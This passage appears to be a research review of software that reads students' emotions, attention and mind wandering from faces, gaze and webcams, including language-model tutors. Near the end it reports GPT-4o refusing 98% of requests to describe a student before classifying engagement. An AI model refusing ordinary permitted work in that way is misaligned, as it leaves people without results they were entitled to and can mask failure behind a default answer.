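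The labellers often needed to see the surroundings, because a student looking down with a calm face could be reading a book or a phone. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a model that processes two versions of each clip, one cropped to the face and one showing the whole scene. It compares the result with written descriptions of the five states, such as yawning for fatigue, and picks the closest match.

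They measured success by average recall, the mean of the recall scores for the five states, so guessing would score 20%. The model reached 61.19% from the face alone and 68.00% with the scene added. Recall for distraction rose from 51% to 70%. Showing the model only the whole scene, without a separate crop of the face, lowered the average to about 58%, apparently because the face took up so little of the picture. *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (2025) reports similar trouble with two general-purpose vision-language models, which take in both images and text. The models recognised happy faces well but failed to detect distraction.

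RAER is more realistic than CK+, but emotions are still easier to recognise in its clips than in a real lesson. The researchers left out students whose heads were heavily obstructed. Two teachers cut the videos at noticeable changes of emotion, and the team kept only the middle 5 to 15 seconds of each piece. They also dropped the 6.5% of clips on which the two sets of labels conflicted. These choices help to explain why the labellers agreed so well (a kappa of 0.83), when trained judges in the AutoTutor study reached only 0.31 at fixed points. All the labels came from outside observers, and nobody asked the students how they felt.

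The test was probably close to person-independent, but Zhao and colleagues say only that they were "striving to exclude overlapping individuals" from the training and test sets. Confusion accounts for only 1.4% of the clips, or about 37, which would leave seven or eight in a typical test set. Classifying one more or one fewer of these correctly would change the recall for confusion by over 12 percentage points, so results on RAER can't establish how well software detects confusion, the state that would be most useful for a tutor to recognize.

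### Classroom systems that report 86 to 88%

Two systems published in 2026 have higher reported figures from real classrooms. In *Enhancing real-time facial emotion recognition in classrooms via Attention-ResNet optimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on classroom images they had collected themselves. Their F1 score of 0.861 is sometimes misread as 86% accuracy. The published abstract doesn't say who labelled the faces or whether the model was tested on students whose images it had been trained on.

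The 88% reported by Nguyen Nam and colleagues comes from trials in a primary, a secondary and a high school in Hanoi. It measures how often the system correctly classified a whole class as actively participating, listening attentively, passively present or disengaged. Three annotators provided the correct answers, giving each five-minute stretch of video a single label. The researchers say the system is better suited to managing a class than to adjusting for individual students. Some of the software's mistakes about individuals also cancel out when it averages over a class of 40, an advantage that a tutor working with one student lacks.

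The system classified individual faces into seven basic emotions with 84.3% accuracy. However, software proposed a label for each face before experts reviewed it. Reviewers who have already seen a suggestion may be inclined to accept it. If they did, part of the 84.3% reflects how well the system matched the labelling software's suggestions, rather than the experts' independent judgement. Nguyen Nam and colleagues also don't report whether they kept pupils used in training out of the test set.

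The paper is also inconsistent about how the system turns emotions into engagement. A class score above 0.64 means active participation in one part of the paper and disengagement in another. Disengagement fits the rest of the method better, since anger and fear raise the score. However, the researchers concede that a pupil who looks angry or sad may be struggling productively with a hard problem.

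| Study | Main result | What the software had to identify | Who supplied the labels | New people in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch and colleagues | AUC 0.61 to 0.87 | Five states, one detector each | Observers in the room | Yes |
| Nand and colleagues | 91.10% validation accuracy | Seven basic emotions, mostly posed | The CK+ collection | No separation described |
| Zhao and colleagues | 68.00% average recall | Five states of one student | Outside annotators | Attempted |
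| Wang and colleagues | F1 of 0.861 | Emotions of students in class | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
| Nguyen Nam and colleagues | 88% accuracy | Four states of a whole class | Annotators watching video | Not stated |

The software has improved, but the difference between the table's 0.61 in 2016 and 88% in 2026 doesn't measure that improvement. The newer high scores come from different tasks, and neither 2026 classroom system has been shown to do as well with pupils it has never seen. The clearest result from a hard, recent test of individual students is the 68% on RAER, and that came from selected clips.

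### Who is misread more often

An average score can hide large differences between students. In *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings*, Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues (2025) examined two widely used models in three learning environments and found that camera angle, lighting, image resolution and skin tone significantly affected the models' estimates. Developers usually train such models on adults in controlled settings.

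Members of the same group quantified these effects in a follow-up with 69 students aged 11 to 18. In *Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?*, Tudur Sadashiva, Mayasandra Prasanna and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of images that differed in one factor to see how much it changed the models' estimates of valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). The effect sizes, in Cohen's d, were 1.07 for lighting, 1.04 for camera angle, 0.92 for skin tone and 0.76 for resolution; 0.8 is conventionally considered large. A student could therefore seem to change mood because she tilted her laptop screen or a cloud covered the sun.

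The researchers grouped students by Fitzpatrick type, a six-step scale from the lightest skin (I) to the darkest (VI). The average error rose at every step for all three models they tested. For valence, the error was nearly a third larger for the darkest skin than for the lightest, rising from 0.179 to 0.230 in EmoNet, a research model, and from 0.240 to 0.312 in the commercial program iMotions. The choice of software mattered about as much as skin tone, since EmoNet made smaller errors on the darkest skin than iMotions did on the lightest. Further training with more varied images halved the gap between groups.

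Ashwin and Biswas found more errors for students with darker skin in their earlier study of 53 children. They blamed training data with too few such faces and too few children aged 10 to 14. Their evidence is weaker because they looked for errors mainly where two programs disagreed, which happened for 16.79% of labels, so they could have missed cases where both programs were wrong in the same way. They also caution that 53 students are too few for firm conclusions about race, age or gender.

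In the Physics Playground study, Bosch and colleagues trained detectors on pupils whom the researchers perceived as white and tested them on the others, then did the reverse. The average AUC was 0.72, about the same as when the detectors were trained and tested within one group. Training on one gender and testing on the other gave 0.73. But these tests included only faces that the software could track, so they could not measure whether it lost some groups' faces more often.

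Girls and boys can also have very different experiences of the tutor when the detector's AUC is similar for both. Observers recorded frustration in 17.5% of observations of girls and 7.4% of observations of boys. If the frustration detector had the same recall and false alarm rate for both groups, its alarms would be right about 25% of the time for girls and 11% for boys. Boys would therefore get more unwanted sympathy for each time they needed it. This comparison depends on the observers' labels being accurate, but the observers may have been quicker to see frustration in girls.

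Learners' age also affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested their model, trained on university students, on primary school pupils aged about ten, and average recall fell from 68% to 41%. The model still detected 75% of fatigue and 64% of distraction, but only 10% of enjoyment and no confusion. Extra training on children's clips raised average recall to 61%, but recall for confusion stayed at zero. The researchers call the original result robust generalisation, which is too favourable given the failure to detect confusion, although the set had fewer than 470 clips and probably included few examples of it.

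Nguyen Nam and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Hanoi. Their system, which was trained on schoolchildren, was 87.3% accurate on individual faces in the primary school and 82.2% accurate in the high school. They suggest that teenagers are less expressive and hide their emotions more. But they tested only one school at each level, so the difference might come from the schools rather than the pupils' ages. Together, the two results suggest that training on the right age group helps, but that older pupils may still be harder to read.

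The evidence on culture is thinner. Nguyen Nam and colleagues think that norms of restraint in Vietnamese classrooms may make older students harder to read, but they didn't compare countries. Zhao and colleagues, whose students were mainly Asian, present the test on younger children as an indirect check on cultural differences, but it tests age and setting instead. A direct check would be to train a detector on students in one country and test it on students in another, using the same lessons and kind of labels. None of the classroom studies described here did that.

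None of them reports separate results for disabled students either. This matters because facial paralysis, tics and tremor change the movements that action units describe. The Physics Playground detector, which relied on head turns and movement, might also label as bored a student who often looks away from the screen or rocks while concentrating. An average score for a whole class cannot show how often this happens.

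## Detecting attention from gaze and webcam video

Suppose the student with the equation has stopped frowning. She has been looking at 3x − 2 = 12 for ten seconds, but she is thinking about lunch. A tutor that checks only whether she is facing the screen will classify her as attentive. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms*, call her state "looking without seeing", because the eyes are on the right thing but the mind takes in very little of it.

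In *Safeguarding Privacy*, Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention earlier work that labelled students as disengaged only when they looked away from their screen and notes. A detector trained on those labels would miss a student who daydreams while looking at the screen, and it might flag one who stares at the ceiling while multiplying out a bracket in her head.

To detect mind wandering, researchers measure how the eyes move as well as where they point. *From the Lab to the Wild* (Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis which found that learners' minds wander during about 30% of the time they spend on educational activities, and that mind wandering explained about 7% of the variation in how much they learned. This is a correlation, and a dull or confusing lesson could cause both the wandering and the poor results.

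### From eye movements to an estimate

Eyes move across a page in jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses, called fixations. People take in visual information only during fixations. Hutt and colleagues cite studies in which people whose minds wandered while reading or looking at pictures made fewer, longer and more widely scattered fixations and blinked more often. Pupil size also gives some information about attention, but it changes with screen brightness too.

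An eye tracker estimates where on the screen the learner is looking many times a second. Software then groups these points into fixations and saccades. Hutt and colleagues summarized the 30 seconds before each moment of interest in 57 numbers, such as the number, duration and spread of fixations. They also tried dividing the screen into a grid of 80 cells and recording the share of fixations in each. A trained model turned the numbers into a probability of mind wandering.

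Gaze differs only slightly between attentive and wandering students. In Hutt and colleagues' classroom data, the clearest sign of mind wandering was that students made fewer fixations (Cohen's d = −0.41). If fixation counts are normally distributed, a random attentive half-minute would contain more fixations than a random wandering one only about 61% of the time. A model can combine many such weak signs, but no single one would justify telling a student that she had drifted off.

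Webcams track gaze less precisely than eye trackers. According to Bühler and colleagues, webcam software can roughly locate where on the screen someone is looking, but it can't measure finer details such as how long a saccade lasts. Some webcam detectors therefore rely mainly on facial expression and head movement.

### Asking learners whether their minds had wandered

The labels come from learners' own reports, which the probe-caught method collects by interrupting them with a prompt. Hutt and colleagues' tutor paused every 90 to 120 seconds, beeped and prompted the student to press one key if she was on task, another if she had drifted off deliberately and a third if she had drifted off unintentionally. If the tutor was speaking, it finished before interrupting. Students answered about 12 probes per session, and the researchers counted both kinds of drifting as mind wandering.

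In the self-caught method, the learner presses a key whenever she notices that her mind has drifted. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, used this method for a new eye-tracking study because probes would have disturbed the way people naturally watch a video. However, the method misses any drifting the learner doesn't notice. *Detecting Aware and Unaware Mind Wandering During Lecture Viewing* (Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues, 2024) reports that learners often experience both aware and unaware mind wandering, and that both are associated with poorer learning. If a learner drifts for a minute without realising it, her eye movements from that minute may enter the training data as an example of attention. When a detector correctly flags a lapse she didn't notice, she may also think the detector is wrong.

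The method used to catch mind wandering can change what a detector learns. Hutt and colleagues cite a study of reading in which the most useful gaze features differed between probe-caught and self-caught episodes. In one set of self-caught recordings, the researchers ended each video clip four seconds before the key press. Otherwise, a detector could have scored well by recognising a hand moving towards the keyboard.

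### Fourteen datasets, tested in the same way

Published scores for detecting mind wandering are hard to compare because each team uses its own data, models and measures. Bodonhelyi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and collected the 14 suitable datasets they could obtain. Seven contained EEG (electrical brain activity recorded from the scalp), four contained gaze, two contained video of faces, and one combined face, gaze and bodily signals such as heart activity. The researchers ran 13 kinds of model, from simple statistical ones to neural networks, and tested each on people left out of its training data.

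The table shows the best model, by F1 score, for three of the datasets. The last column, calculated from the base rates, gives the F1 of a program that always reports mind wandering.

| Setting and signal | People | Base rate | Precision | Recall | AUC | F1 | F1 if always reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, research eye tracker | 43 | 47% | 61% | 72% | 0.675 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
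| Home, gaze from webcam (New Hampshire) | 47 | 31% | 37% | 83% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Home, face video from webcam (Korea) | 10 | 24% | 35% | 54% | 0.555 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The precision figures are not directly comparable because the base rates differ. AUC does not depend on the base rate, and it falls from 0.675 in the laboratory to 0.555 for face video at home (0.5 is chance). The equipment may explain the drop, but the tasks and the ways of collecting labels also differed. The Korean result is especially uncertain because the dataset had ten people and a tenth of them were held back for the final test, so the result rests on one or two people.

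The 83% recall in the New Hampshire data is less impressive than it looks, because at a precision of 37% the model must have reported mind wandering in roughly two thirds of all cases. The last two columns show that in each row, the best model's F1 is only two to four points above that of a program that uses no data about the learner.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues use a more lenient comparison, a program that guesses at random in proportion to the base rate of mind wandering. By that standard, their models also beat chance on two other datasets of webcam gaze recorded in people's homes, with F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.54. But the AUCs were 0.51 and 0.48, so the models could not tell mind wandering from attention, and a program that always reported mind wandering would have had a higher F1 on both datasets. Only one of the three home datasets with webcam gaze therefore gave results better than guessing.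 The effect of such errors on a student during a lesson would depend on how the tutor responds when it detects mind wandering.

Adding more sensors did not reliably help. In the dataset that combined several signals, gaze alone gave an AUC of 0.62, but the best model using all the signals scored 0.44. The team that collected the data had found that combining the signals worked best. Bodonhelyi and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the two teams divided people between training and testing. The dataset has only 66 people, so either result could be partly due to chance.

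Scores rose when the researchers trained models on the seconds after a learner reported mind wandering instead of the seconds before. On the laboratory gaze data, F1 went from 0.66 to 0.77. They think learners go back over what they missed, which leaves a recognisable pattern in their gaze. That is possible, but the examples of wandering all came straight after a report, unlike the examples of attention. The model may have learned partly to detect that someone had just pressed a key, which would be no use to a tutor whose students don't report their lapses.

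### Scores from people the model has already seen

One of the EEG datasets shows how much the choice of test can matter. A team in China recorded 14 people who watched educational videos and either concentrated or planned for the future. The team's model reached an AUC of 0.876 when tested on people who had also contributed to the training data. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested models on new people from the same dataset, the best AUC was 0.591. Given one recording from each state, the team's model would rank the two wrongly about one time in eight, and the best of the later models about two times in five.

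Suppose Ana reports mind wandering at 80% of her probes and Ben at 10% of his. A model trained on both can learn to recognise Ana's brain signals and label them all "wandering". It will usually be right about Ana and Ben without having learned anything about attention, so it will be no help with a new student. A model may also learn a real sign of mind wandering that is specific to one person, such as how Ana's signals change when her attention drifts.

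The two analyses used different models, so the choice of test people may not explain the whole gap. A Canadian dataset allows a cleaner comparison. The researchers recorded EEG during real university lectures and ran both kinds of test. Their models worked well when the training data included the person being tested, but did no better than chance on new people.

Testing a model on students it was trained on is sometimes appropriate. A tutor could give a new student a few dozen probes over her first lessons and adjust its model to her. To test that tutor fairly, researchers would train the model on her early lessons and test it on her later ones. But many tutors will have to assess students who have never answered a probe, and only the person-independent score is relevant to those tutors.

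### Eye trackers in a biology class

Hutt and colleagues tested gaze detection in an ordinary American high school. They attached $99 eye trackers to laptops and had 135 students use GuruTutor, which teaches biology through conversation with an animated character. Classes had 14 to 30 students, who could fidget, whisper to their neighbours and occasionally put their heads on the desk. Most students set up the trackers themselves by following on-screen instructions.

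The researchers obtained gaze data from 85% of the 270 possible sessions. They lost the rest to faulty drivers, attempted computer updates during lessons, and students who failed to calibrate the eye tracker after three attempts. In the sessions that worked, the tracker followed at least one eye in a median of 95% of samples, and both eyes in 75%. The researchers could not use 386 of the 2,720 probes because there was too little gaze data from the preceding 30 seconds.

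Mind wandering was harder to detect. On the recorded data, Hutt and colleagues report a precision of 55%, a recall of 65% and an F1 of 0.59 for students who were not in the training data. The precision does not fit the rest of their results. Students reported mind wandering at 23% of the probes, and the detector flagged 65% of those cases and 52% of the others. In 1,000 probes, that would give about 150 correct detections and 400 false alarms, for a precision of about 27% and an F1 of about 0.38.

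A live test with 39 new students gives a better idea of how well the detector works. When it estimated during the lesson that a student's mind might have wandered, the tutor asked her whether it had. (A later classroom trial used such estimates to change the teaching itself.) The detector caught 55% of the mind wandering that students reported, and 32% of its alarms were right. Students reported mind wandering 27% of the times they were asked in this test, so the alarms were only slightly more useful than asking at random.

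In live use, the detector's F1 was 0.40. Hutt and colleagues attribute the apparent drop from 0.59 partly to missing gaze data. They had excluded missing data from the earlier analysis but could not avoid it in a live lesson. If the earlier F1 was actually about 0.38, the detector performed about equally well in both tests.

In the same classroom, models using gaze detected mind wandering better than models using facial expression. On about 1,700 probes with both signals, two gaze models had F1 scores of 0.45 and 0.49, while two face models had 0.31 and 0.30. A program that always reported mind wandering would have scored about 0.36. Combining the two signals gave no clear benefit when both were present, though it helped a little when one was missing.

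### From the laboratory to a webcam at home

Few students have an eye tracker, but most laptops have a webcam. Bühler and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on webcam video from a laboratory would work in people's homes. They trained it on 135 American university students reading a scientific text and tested it on 15 Korean students watching an hour-long lecture at home. The place, task, country and method of collecting labels all changed at once, which made the test demanding but also makes it hard to say which change mattered.

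The researchers did not have enough video of mind wandering to train a large neural network from nothing. They started with one that had learned to recognise basic facial expressions in a varied collection of photographs, and used its internal features as the input for new models. They measured success as the share of the distance between chance and perfection that a model covered:

improvement above chance = (score − chance) ÷ (perfect score − chance)

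The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance equals the base rate. On new people from the laboratory data, the best model scored 0.398 against a chance level of 0.30, which is 14% of the way from chance to a perfect score. In the Korean homes, the best score was 0.265 against a chance level of 0.17, or 11.4% of the way.

*Safeguarding Privacy* summarises the same study's results as 25% above chance within the laboratory data and 14% across the two datasets. Those figures match the best F1 scores, 0.48 and 0.36, which Bühler and colleagues found by trying nine thresholds for each model. The lower pair is a safer guide, because a designer has to choose a threshold before knowing the right answers and because indiscriminate flagging can raise F1 here too. One laboratory model reached 0.46 by flagging practically every clip.

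Performance seems to drop between the laboratory and the home in both pairs of figures, but not when measured by AUC. For one of the models, AUC was 0.60 in the laboratory and 0.66 in the homes. The move may have had little effect on performance, and the bigger problem is that the detector was already weak in the laboratory. At home, where the base rate of mind wandering was 17%, one version detected 83% of the mind wandering with a precision of 22%, and another detected 23% with a precision of 29%.

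The detector was more useful for judging a whole lecture than a particular moment. After the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.3, the share of time it classed as mind wandering correlated at 0.80 with the share each Korean student reported. With the standard threshold of 0.5, the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant. Fifteen people are too few to confirm the result, but it is plausible because random mistakes tend to cancel out over an hour. A tutor could perhaps use such an estimate to suggest a review after a lecture, even if it could not tell which sentence the student had missed.

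The face may show few signs of mind wandering beyond those software already detects, since a daydreaming face often looks like an attentive one. Bühler and colleagues cite a study in which human observers tried to spot mind wandering in the laboratory clips. The observers' F1 was 0.41, about the same as the software's. Better models might still pick up signs that people overlook.

### Glasses, movement and the learners left out

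Glasses can interfere with gaze tracking because they reflect the screen and hide the eyes. In *Safeguarding Privacy*, Bodonhelyi and colleagues show an example in which widely used software misplaced a student's eyes but still reported a confidence above 0.97. A tutor that discarded only low-confidence readings would have kept this one. The problem could affect many learners, since about 48% of Europeans wore glasses in 2020.

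It is less clear whether glasses make the final estimate worse. In one mind-wandering dataset, the F1 was 0.25 for people with glasses and 0.53 for people without, but in another it was 0.59 with glasses and 0.48 without. The test sets contained between one and three people with glasses, so these differences could come from the individuals rather than their glasses. Giving the model extra information about the glasses did not improve overall results on any of the three mind-wandering datasets. Some earlier eye-tracking studies excluded people with glasses or eye disorders, so their accuracy for those people is unknown.

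Movement interrupts gaze tracking, much as it made the software lose faces in Physics Playground, and Hutt and colleagues also doubt that the gaps are random. A student with her head on the desk may well have stopped listening, but the detector can't measure her gaze. Treating every gap as inattention would also cause errors, because another student might be writing notes or talking to the teacher.

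Bühler and colleagues also found that their detectors worked better for women than for men. With one model, the improvement above chance was 19.5% for women and 8.7% for men in the laboratory, and 18.9% for women and 4.3% for men in the Korean homes. They suspect the gap comes from the training data, in which women were the majority and reported more mind wandering. The home figures are rough because they come from only about eight women and seven men. Nearly all the participants in both datasets were university students, and the researchers did not test the detectors on children.

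Researchers know least about neurodivergent learners, such as those with ADHD. In the 2026 benchmark, Bodonhelyi and colleagues excluded these learners' data from two home gaze datasets, including the one from New Hampshire, to keep the comparisons consistent. The 37% precision and 83% recall in the table therefore do not show how well webcam gaze would work for them. They may be among the learners a tutor most needs to read correctly, since research cited in the benchmark links mind wandering with the hyperactivity and impulsivity typical of ADHD.

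The second dataset comes from a 2025 study by Jaiyeola and colleagues, who used webcams to track people's eyes as they read at home. Models trained on neurotypical readers had an AUC of 0.52, which is close to guessing. According to Bodonhelyi and colleagues, the study found that models adjusted to individual learners were more accurate, including for neurodivergent people. That is a reason to try personal calibration, though the student would have to answer questions about her attention before the tutor could estimate it.

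## Language-model tutors that look at the learner's face

The designer of a conventional tutor decides in advance how it will respond to each reading. A tutor that runs on a large language model can instead use the reading in whatever it writes next. Developers can give the model information about the learner's face in two main ways, and errors arise at different points in each.

### A description or a picture

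In the first design, a separate detector analyses the video and passes its result to the language model as text, such as the label "negative" or a description of the face. The language model never receives the image, so if the detector labels concentration as anger, only the student's messages can reveal the mistake. Converting the result to text can also lose information, such as the detector's confidence. The language model may receive the word "confused" whether that confidence was 51% or 95%.

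The same design works with other sensors. *EduGage* (2026), a benchmark for estimating engagement during video lessons, includes a test in which GPT-5-mini was given a short text summary of each sensor's readings, then predicted the learner's engagement and gave brief reasons.

In the second design, the developer sends a picture of the learner to a model that accepts both images and text. The model can then use details that a list of facial movements leaves out, such as the phones and books that helped Zhao and colleagues to recognise distraction. But the system has to choose which frame to send, and a single frame may catch a blink or miss a frown. The model may also reply without first producing a score, so if the reply is poor, the developer can't easily tell whether the model misread the face or read it correctly and responded badly.

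### Fluent wording for a weak estimate

If the detector gives a 0.7 probability that the student with the equation is confused, and the tutor writes, "I can see this bracket is confusing you," the message leaves out the 30% chance that the student is not confused.

A written explanation can make a weak estimate look even stronger. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Detect Attention in Educational Videos*, Becquet, Lallé and colleagues (2026) used gaze rather than faces. They drew each student's gaze as a red circle on 20-second clips of a chemistry lecture and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the student was attentive. The model matched the students' own ratings about 60% of the time, while a program that always answered "attentive" would have matched them 80% of the time.

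The model's explanations did little to reveal its low accuracy. In one case it reported "clear semantic alignment" because a student's gaze had rested on some hazard symbols for about 15 seconds. Becquet and colleagues think the model followed the gaze well enough but could not infer attention from it, since people can look at something without paying attention to it. They suggest that such explanations may increase users' trust if developers combine them with a more accurate method, but at the model's current accuracy, any extra trust would be misplaced.

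Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how often models make unsupported claims in free-form descriptions of people's emotions. They split each description into separate claims and checked each one against the recording. The evidence did not support 24.4% of GPT-4o's claims or 18.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Two models built specially for emotion, AffectGPT and Emotion-LLaMA, did worse, at 32.4% and 35.6%. The recordings did not come from tutoring, but in any setting, a description with more claims is more likely to contain an unsupported one. If Gemini's errors were independent, a description with four claims would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one.

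*EmotionHallucer* (2025) tested 38 models, which generally did better on the psychology of emotion than on recognising emotion in real material. A model like this could write a sensible paragraph about frustration to a student who isn't frustrated. *EmoCaliber* (2025) reports that such models often fail to express uncertainty about unfamiliar problems, and proposes training them to state their confidence.

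### Challenging or encouraging the student

The mathematics tutor in *MathBuddy* uses the first design with two detectors. One classifies the student's message as bored, engaged or neutral. The other runs in the browser and classifies the face as happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted or neutral. When the student sends a message, the system adds up how long each expression has lasted since the previous one and gives recent expressions more weight:

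weight = ½ ^ (seconds since the expression ended ÷ 120)

If an angry expression lasted ten seconds and ended two minutes ago, the system counts it as five seconds. It then classifies the readings from text and face as positive, neutral or negative and merges them. A positive or negative reading overrides a neutral one, and if the two readings conflict, the system uses the one with higher confidence.

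The language model is instructed to challenge students whose emotion is positive and motivate those whose emotion is negative. The paper is inconsistent about neutral students. The tutor challenges them according to the introduction and the published prompt, but motivates them according to the description of the teaching strategy.

Neither detector can output confusion, although the prompt lists it as a negative emotion. If the student with the equation frowned in concentration, the face detector might label her angry or sad. The combined reading would then be negative even if her message was neutral, and the tutor would try to motivate a student who was already working hard.

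The paper's largest reported gain came from a test on 327 existing tutoring conversations, using emotions detected from text alone rather than faces. A scoring model compared each tutor reply with a reference reply. With Google's LearnLM as the tutor, the scoring model chose the tutor's reply 59% of the time without emotion information and 82% with it. With a longer prompt, the figure was 46% either way. For a smaller model with the longer prompt, adding the emotion without saying how to respond to it cut the figure from 33% to 12%.

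The researchers tested the full system, including the webcam, with 30 people aged 15 to 55. Each person had one session of up to ten minutes with the emotional adaptation on and another with it off. Average ratings of the tutor were generally higher with it on. Positive facial expressions also lasted slightly longer (1.14 seconds compared with 0.93), but this was the only significant difference among the three kinds of expression tested. The researchers gave participants a short knowledge test before and after, but don't report how the scores changed.

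Participants then reviewed the emotion labels from their own conversations and corrected those they thought were wrong. By this standard, the system was right 60% of the time.

| Emotion after participants' corrections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 57% | 98% |
| Neutral | 71% | 15% |
| Positive | 79% | 41% |

Together, these figures imply that the system labelled roughly four in five messages negative, while participants judged about half to be negative. The text detector never reported boredom during the study, so the negative readings must have come from the face. The merging rule made the problem worse by discarding neutral readings from the text. Even the 60% figure may be too high, because participants, like the experts in the Hanoi study, started from the software's labels.

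People rated the adaptive tutor more highly even though it often misread them. Perhaps they just liked being encouraged. Comparing it with a tutor that encouraged everyone, whatever their expression, would show whether the readings contributed to the higher ratings. The questionnaire covered whether the tutor seemed aware of the participant's feelings, but it did not measure trust.

### Turning facial movements into phrases

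*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* compares the two designs using GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as tutors, with four versions of each. The first version received only the text of the conversation. The second also received a random frame from a video of the student's face, and the third received the frame with the strongest expression instead. The fourth received a written description of the face but no picture.

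Software estimates the intensity of eight action units in every frame and subtracts the person's baseline to write the description. It then takes the highest value of each action unit in the clip and looks up a phrase. For a smile, a value from 1.0 to 1.6 becomes "slightly smiles", 1.6 to 2.8 becomes "moderately smiles", and anything higher becomes "strongly smiles". The same limits apply to lowered brows, so a value of 1.5 becomes "slightly knits eyebrows".

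The researchers chose these limits through discussion and by trying expressions on themselves. The phrases are more precise than the measurements they are based on. On a standard set of recordings, the software's average error for lowered brows was 0.49, and the "slightly" range is only 0.6 wide. A true value of 1.3 could easily come out as 0.8, which produces no phrase, or as 1.8, which becomes "moderately". Because the description is based on the highest value, one bad frame can determine it.

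A different error occurs when a hand covers part of the face or the head turns too far. The software sets the missing values to zero, so the language model receives the same information as it would for a face at rest. The browser software in *MathBuddy* similarly reports "neutral" when it finds no face.

The students in this experiment were simulated. GPT-5.1 played a school student listening to an explanation, usually in silence, and chose a facial expression for each turn. The matching video showed a real person imitating that expression on request. Three tutor models each covered the same 320 science and mathematics problems, for a total of 960 conversations of five turns each.

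For each tutor model, five people then ranked the four replies at one point in each of 100 conversations. They scored each pair of versions +1 if the first responded better to the student's face, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. The table shows the average scores for empathy.

| Comparison | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description against text only | +0.35 | +0.51 | +0.17 |
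| Strongest frame against random frame | +0.19 | +0.60 | +0.13 |
| Written description against strongest frame | +0.21 | −0.20 | −0.02 (not significant) |

Descriptions improved the empathy ratings for all three models, and the raters found no consistent loss of teaching quality. Neither design was better overall, but descriptions used less input. The researchers estimate that even a small picture multiplies the amount of input per turn by 1.3 to more than 6.

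The second row does not clearly support the researchers' conclusion that a tutor needs software to pick out the strongest expression. The versions with a description or the strongest frame also had an instruction to "NEVER ignore the student's facial expression", which the other two versions lacked. That instruction could explain some or all of the difference. In a real lesson, it would also push the tutor to respond to doubtful readings that it might do better to disregard.

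The ratings also don't measure whether the tutor read emotions correctly. The faces were posed and the students were simulated, so there was no real feeling to compare with the reply. Raters judged whether the reply suited the face they saw. A tutor that mistook a frown of concentration for confusion could score well if the raters made the same mistake. The study did not measure learners' trust either, since no real learners took part.

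### Judging engagement without special training

A tutor that receives pictures depends on how well its model can judge a learner. Researchers have tested this by giving vision-language models written instructions but no training for the task. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used 1,071 clips of people on a learning platform, which experts had sorted into four levels of engagement. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) used one frame from each of 300 webcam clips, also with four levels. The table gives the best usable accuracy for each model, before any structured questionnaire.

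| Study and date | Model | Judgement | Accuracy | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students’ Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions*, June 2025 | Llama-3.2-11B | Five states | 51% | 20% |
| Same study | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Five states | 55% | 20% |
| Vedernikov and colleagues, November 2025 | VILA 1.5 8B | Four levels | 24% | 25% (random guess) |
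| Same study | InternVL2 8B | Four levels | 35% | 25% (random guess) |
| Same study | LLaVA 1.6 7B | Four levels | 40% | 25% (random guess) |
| Becquet and colleagues, May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Attentive or not, from gaze | 61% | 80% |
| Goyal and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-4o | Four levels | 32% | 35% |
| Same study | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Four levels | 35% | 35% |
| Same study | CLIP | Four levels | 37% | 35% |
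| Same study | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Four levels | 39% | 35% |

The two models in the first study did best, mainly because of the happy faces, but they detected at most 2% of the distracted students. Their F1 scores for confusion, the state a tutor would most want to identify, were 0.27 and 0.65, a large difference between models.

Goyal and colleagues also tested BLIP, which matched the 35% score by calling every student "engaged". GPT-4o erred in the other direction with the first two prompts, labelling between 82% and 95% of students "barely engaged". No model's kappa was above about 0.10, even with a version of the measure that gives partial credit for near misses. One possible explanation is that CLIP internally grouped the pictures by the student's identity and appearance, with all four levels of engagement mixed together in each group.

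A small change to the prompt raised LLaVA's accuracy on the same pictures from 5% to 39%. When the researchers ran GPT-4o three times with the same prompt, it gave the same answer every time for only 68% of the pictures. When the prompt required it to describe the student first, it refused 98% of the requests. The researchers counted each refusal as "engaged", so GPT-4o scored 36% accuracy while classifying almost none of the pictures. A tutor with a similar default could appear to work while its model was declining to answer.

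The models did much better on photographs of whole classes, where CLIP and GPT-4o reached kappas of 0.60 and 0.58, close to the level classroom observers need to qualify. But the researchers had calculated the correct answers from visible actions such as raising a hand or using a phone, and GPT-4o's best prompt listed those same actions. The result shows that a model can recognise obvious behaviour, which is easier than judging one quiet student's engagement.

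Stronger models have come out since most of these were current, and they may do better. Greater size alone did not help in the November 2025 study, where the 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 scored 30% on video, compared with 35% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Using a model to find unreliable labels

Asking better questions improved accuracy more than using a bigger model. Vedernikov and colleagues had InternVL2 answer 15 yes-or-no questions about visible behaviour, such as whether the student was yawning or using a phone, before it chose a level. Accuracy rose from 35% to 45%, and then to 51% when the model received 16 frames per clip instead of eight.

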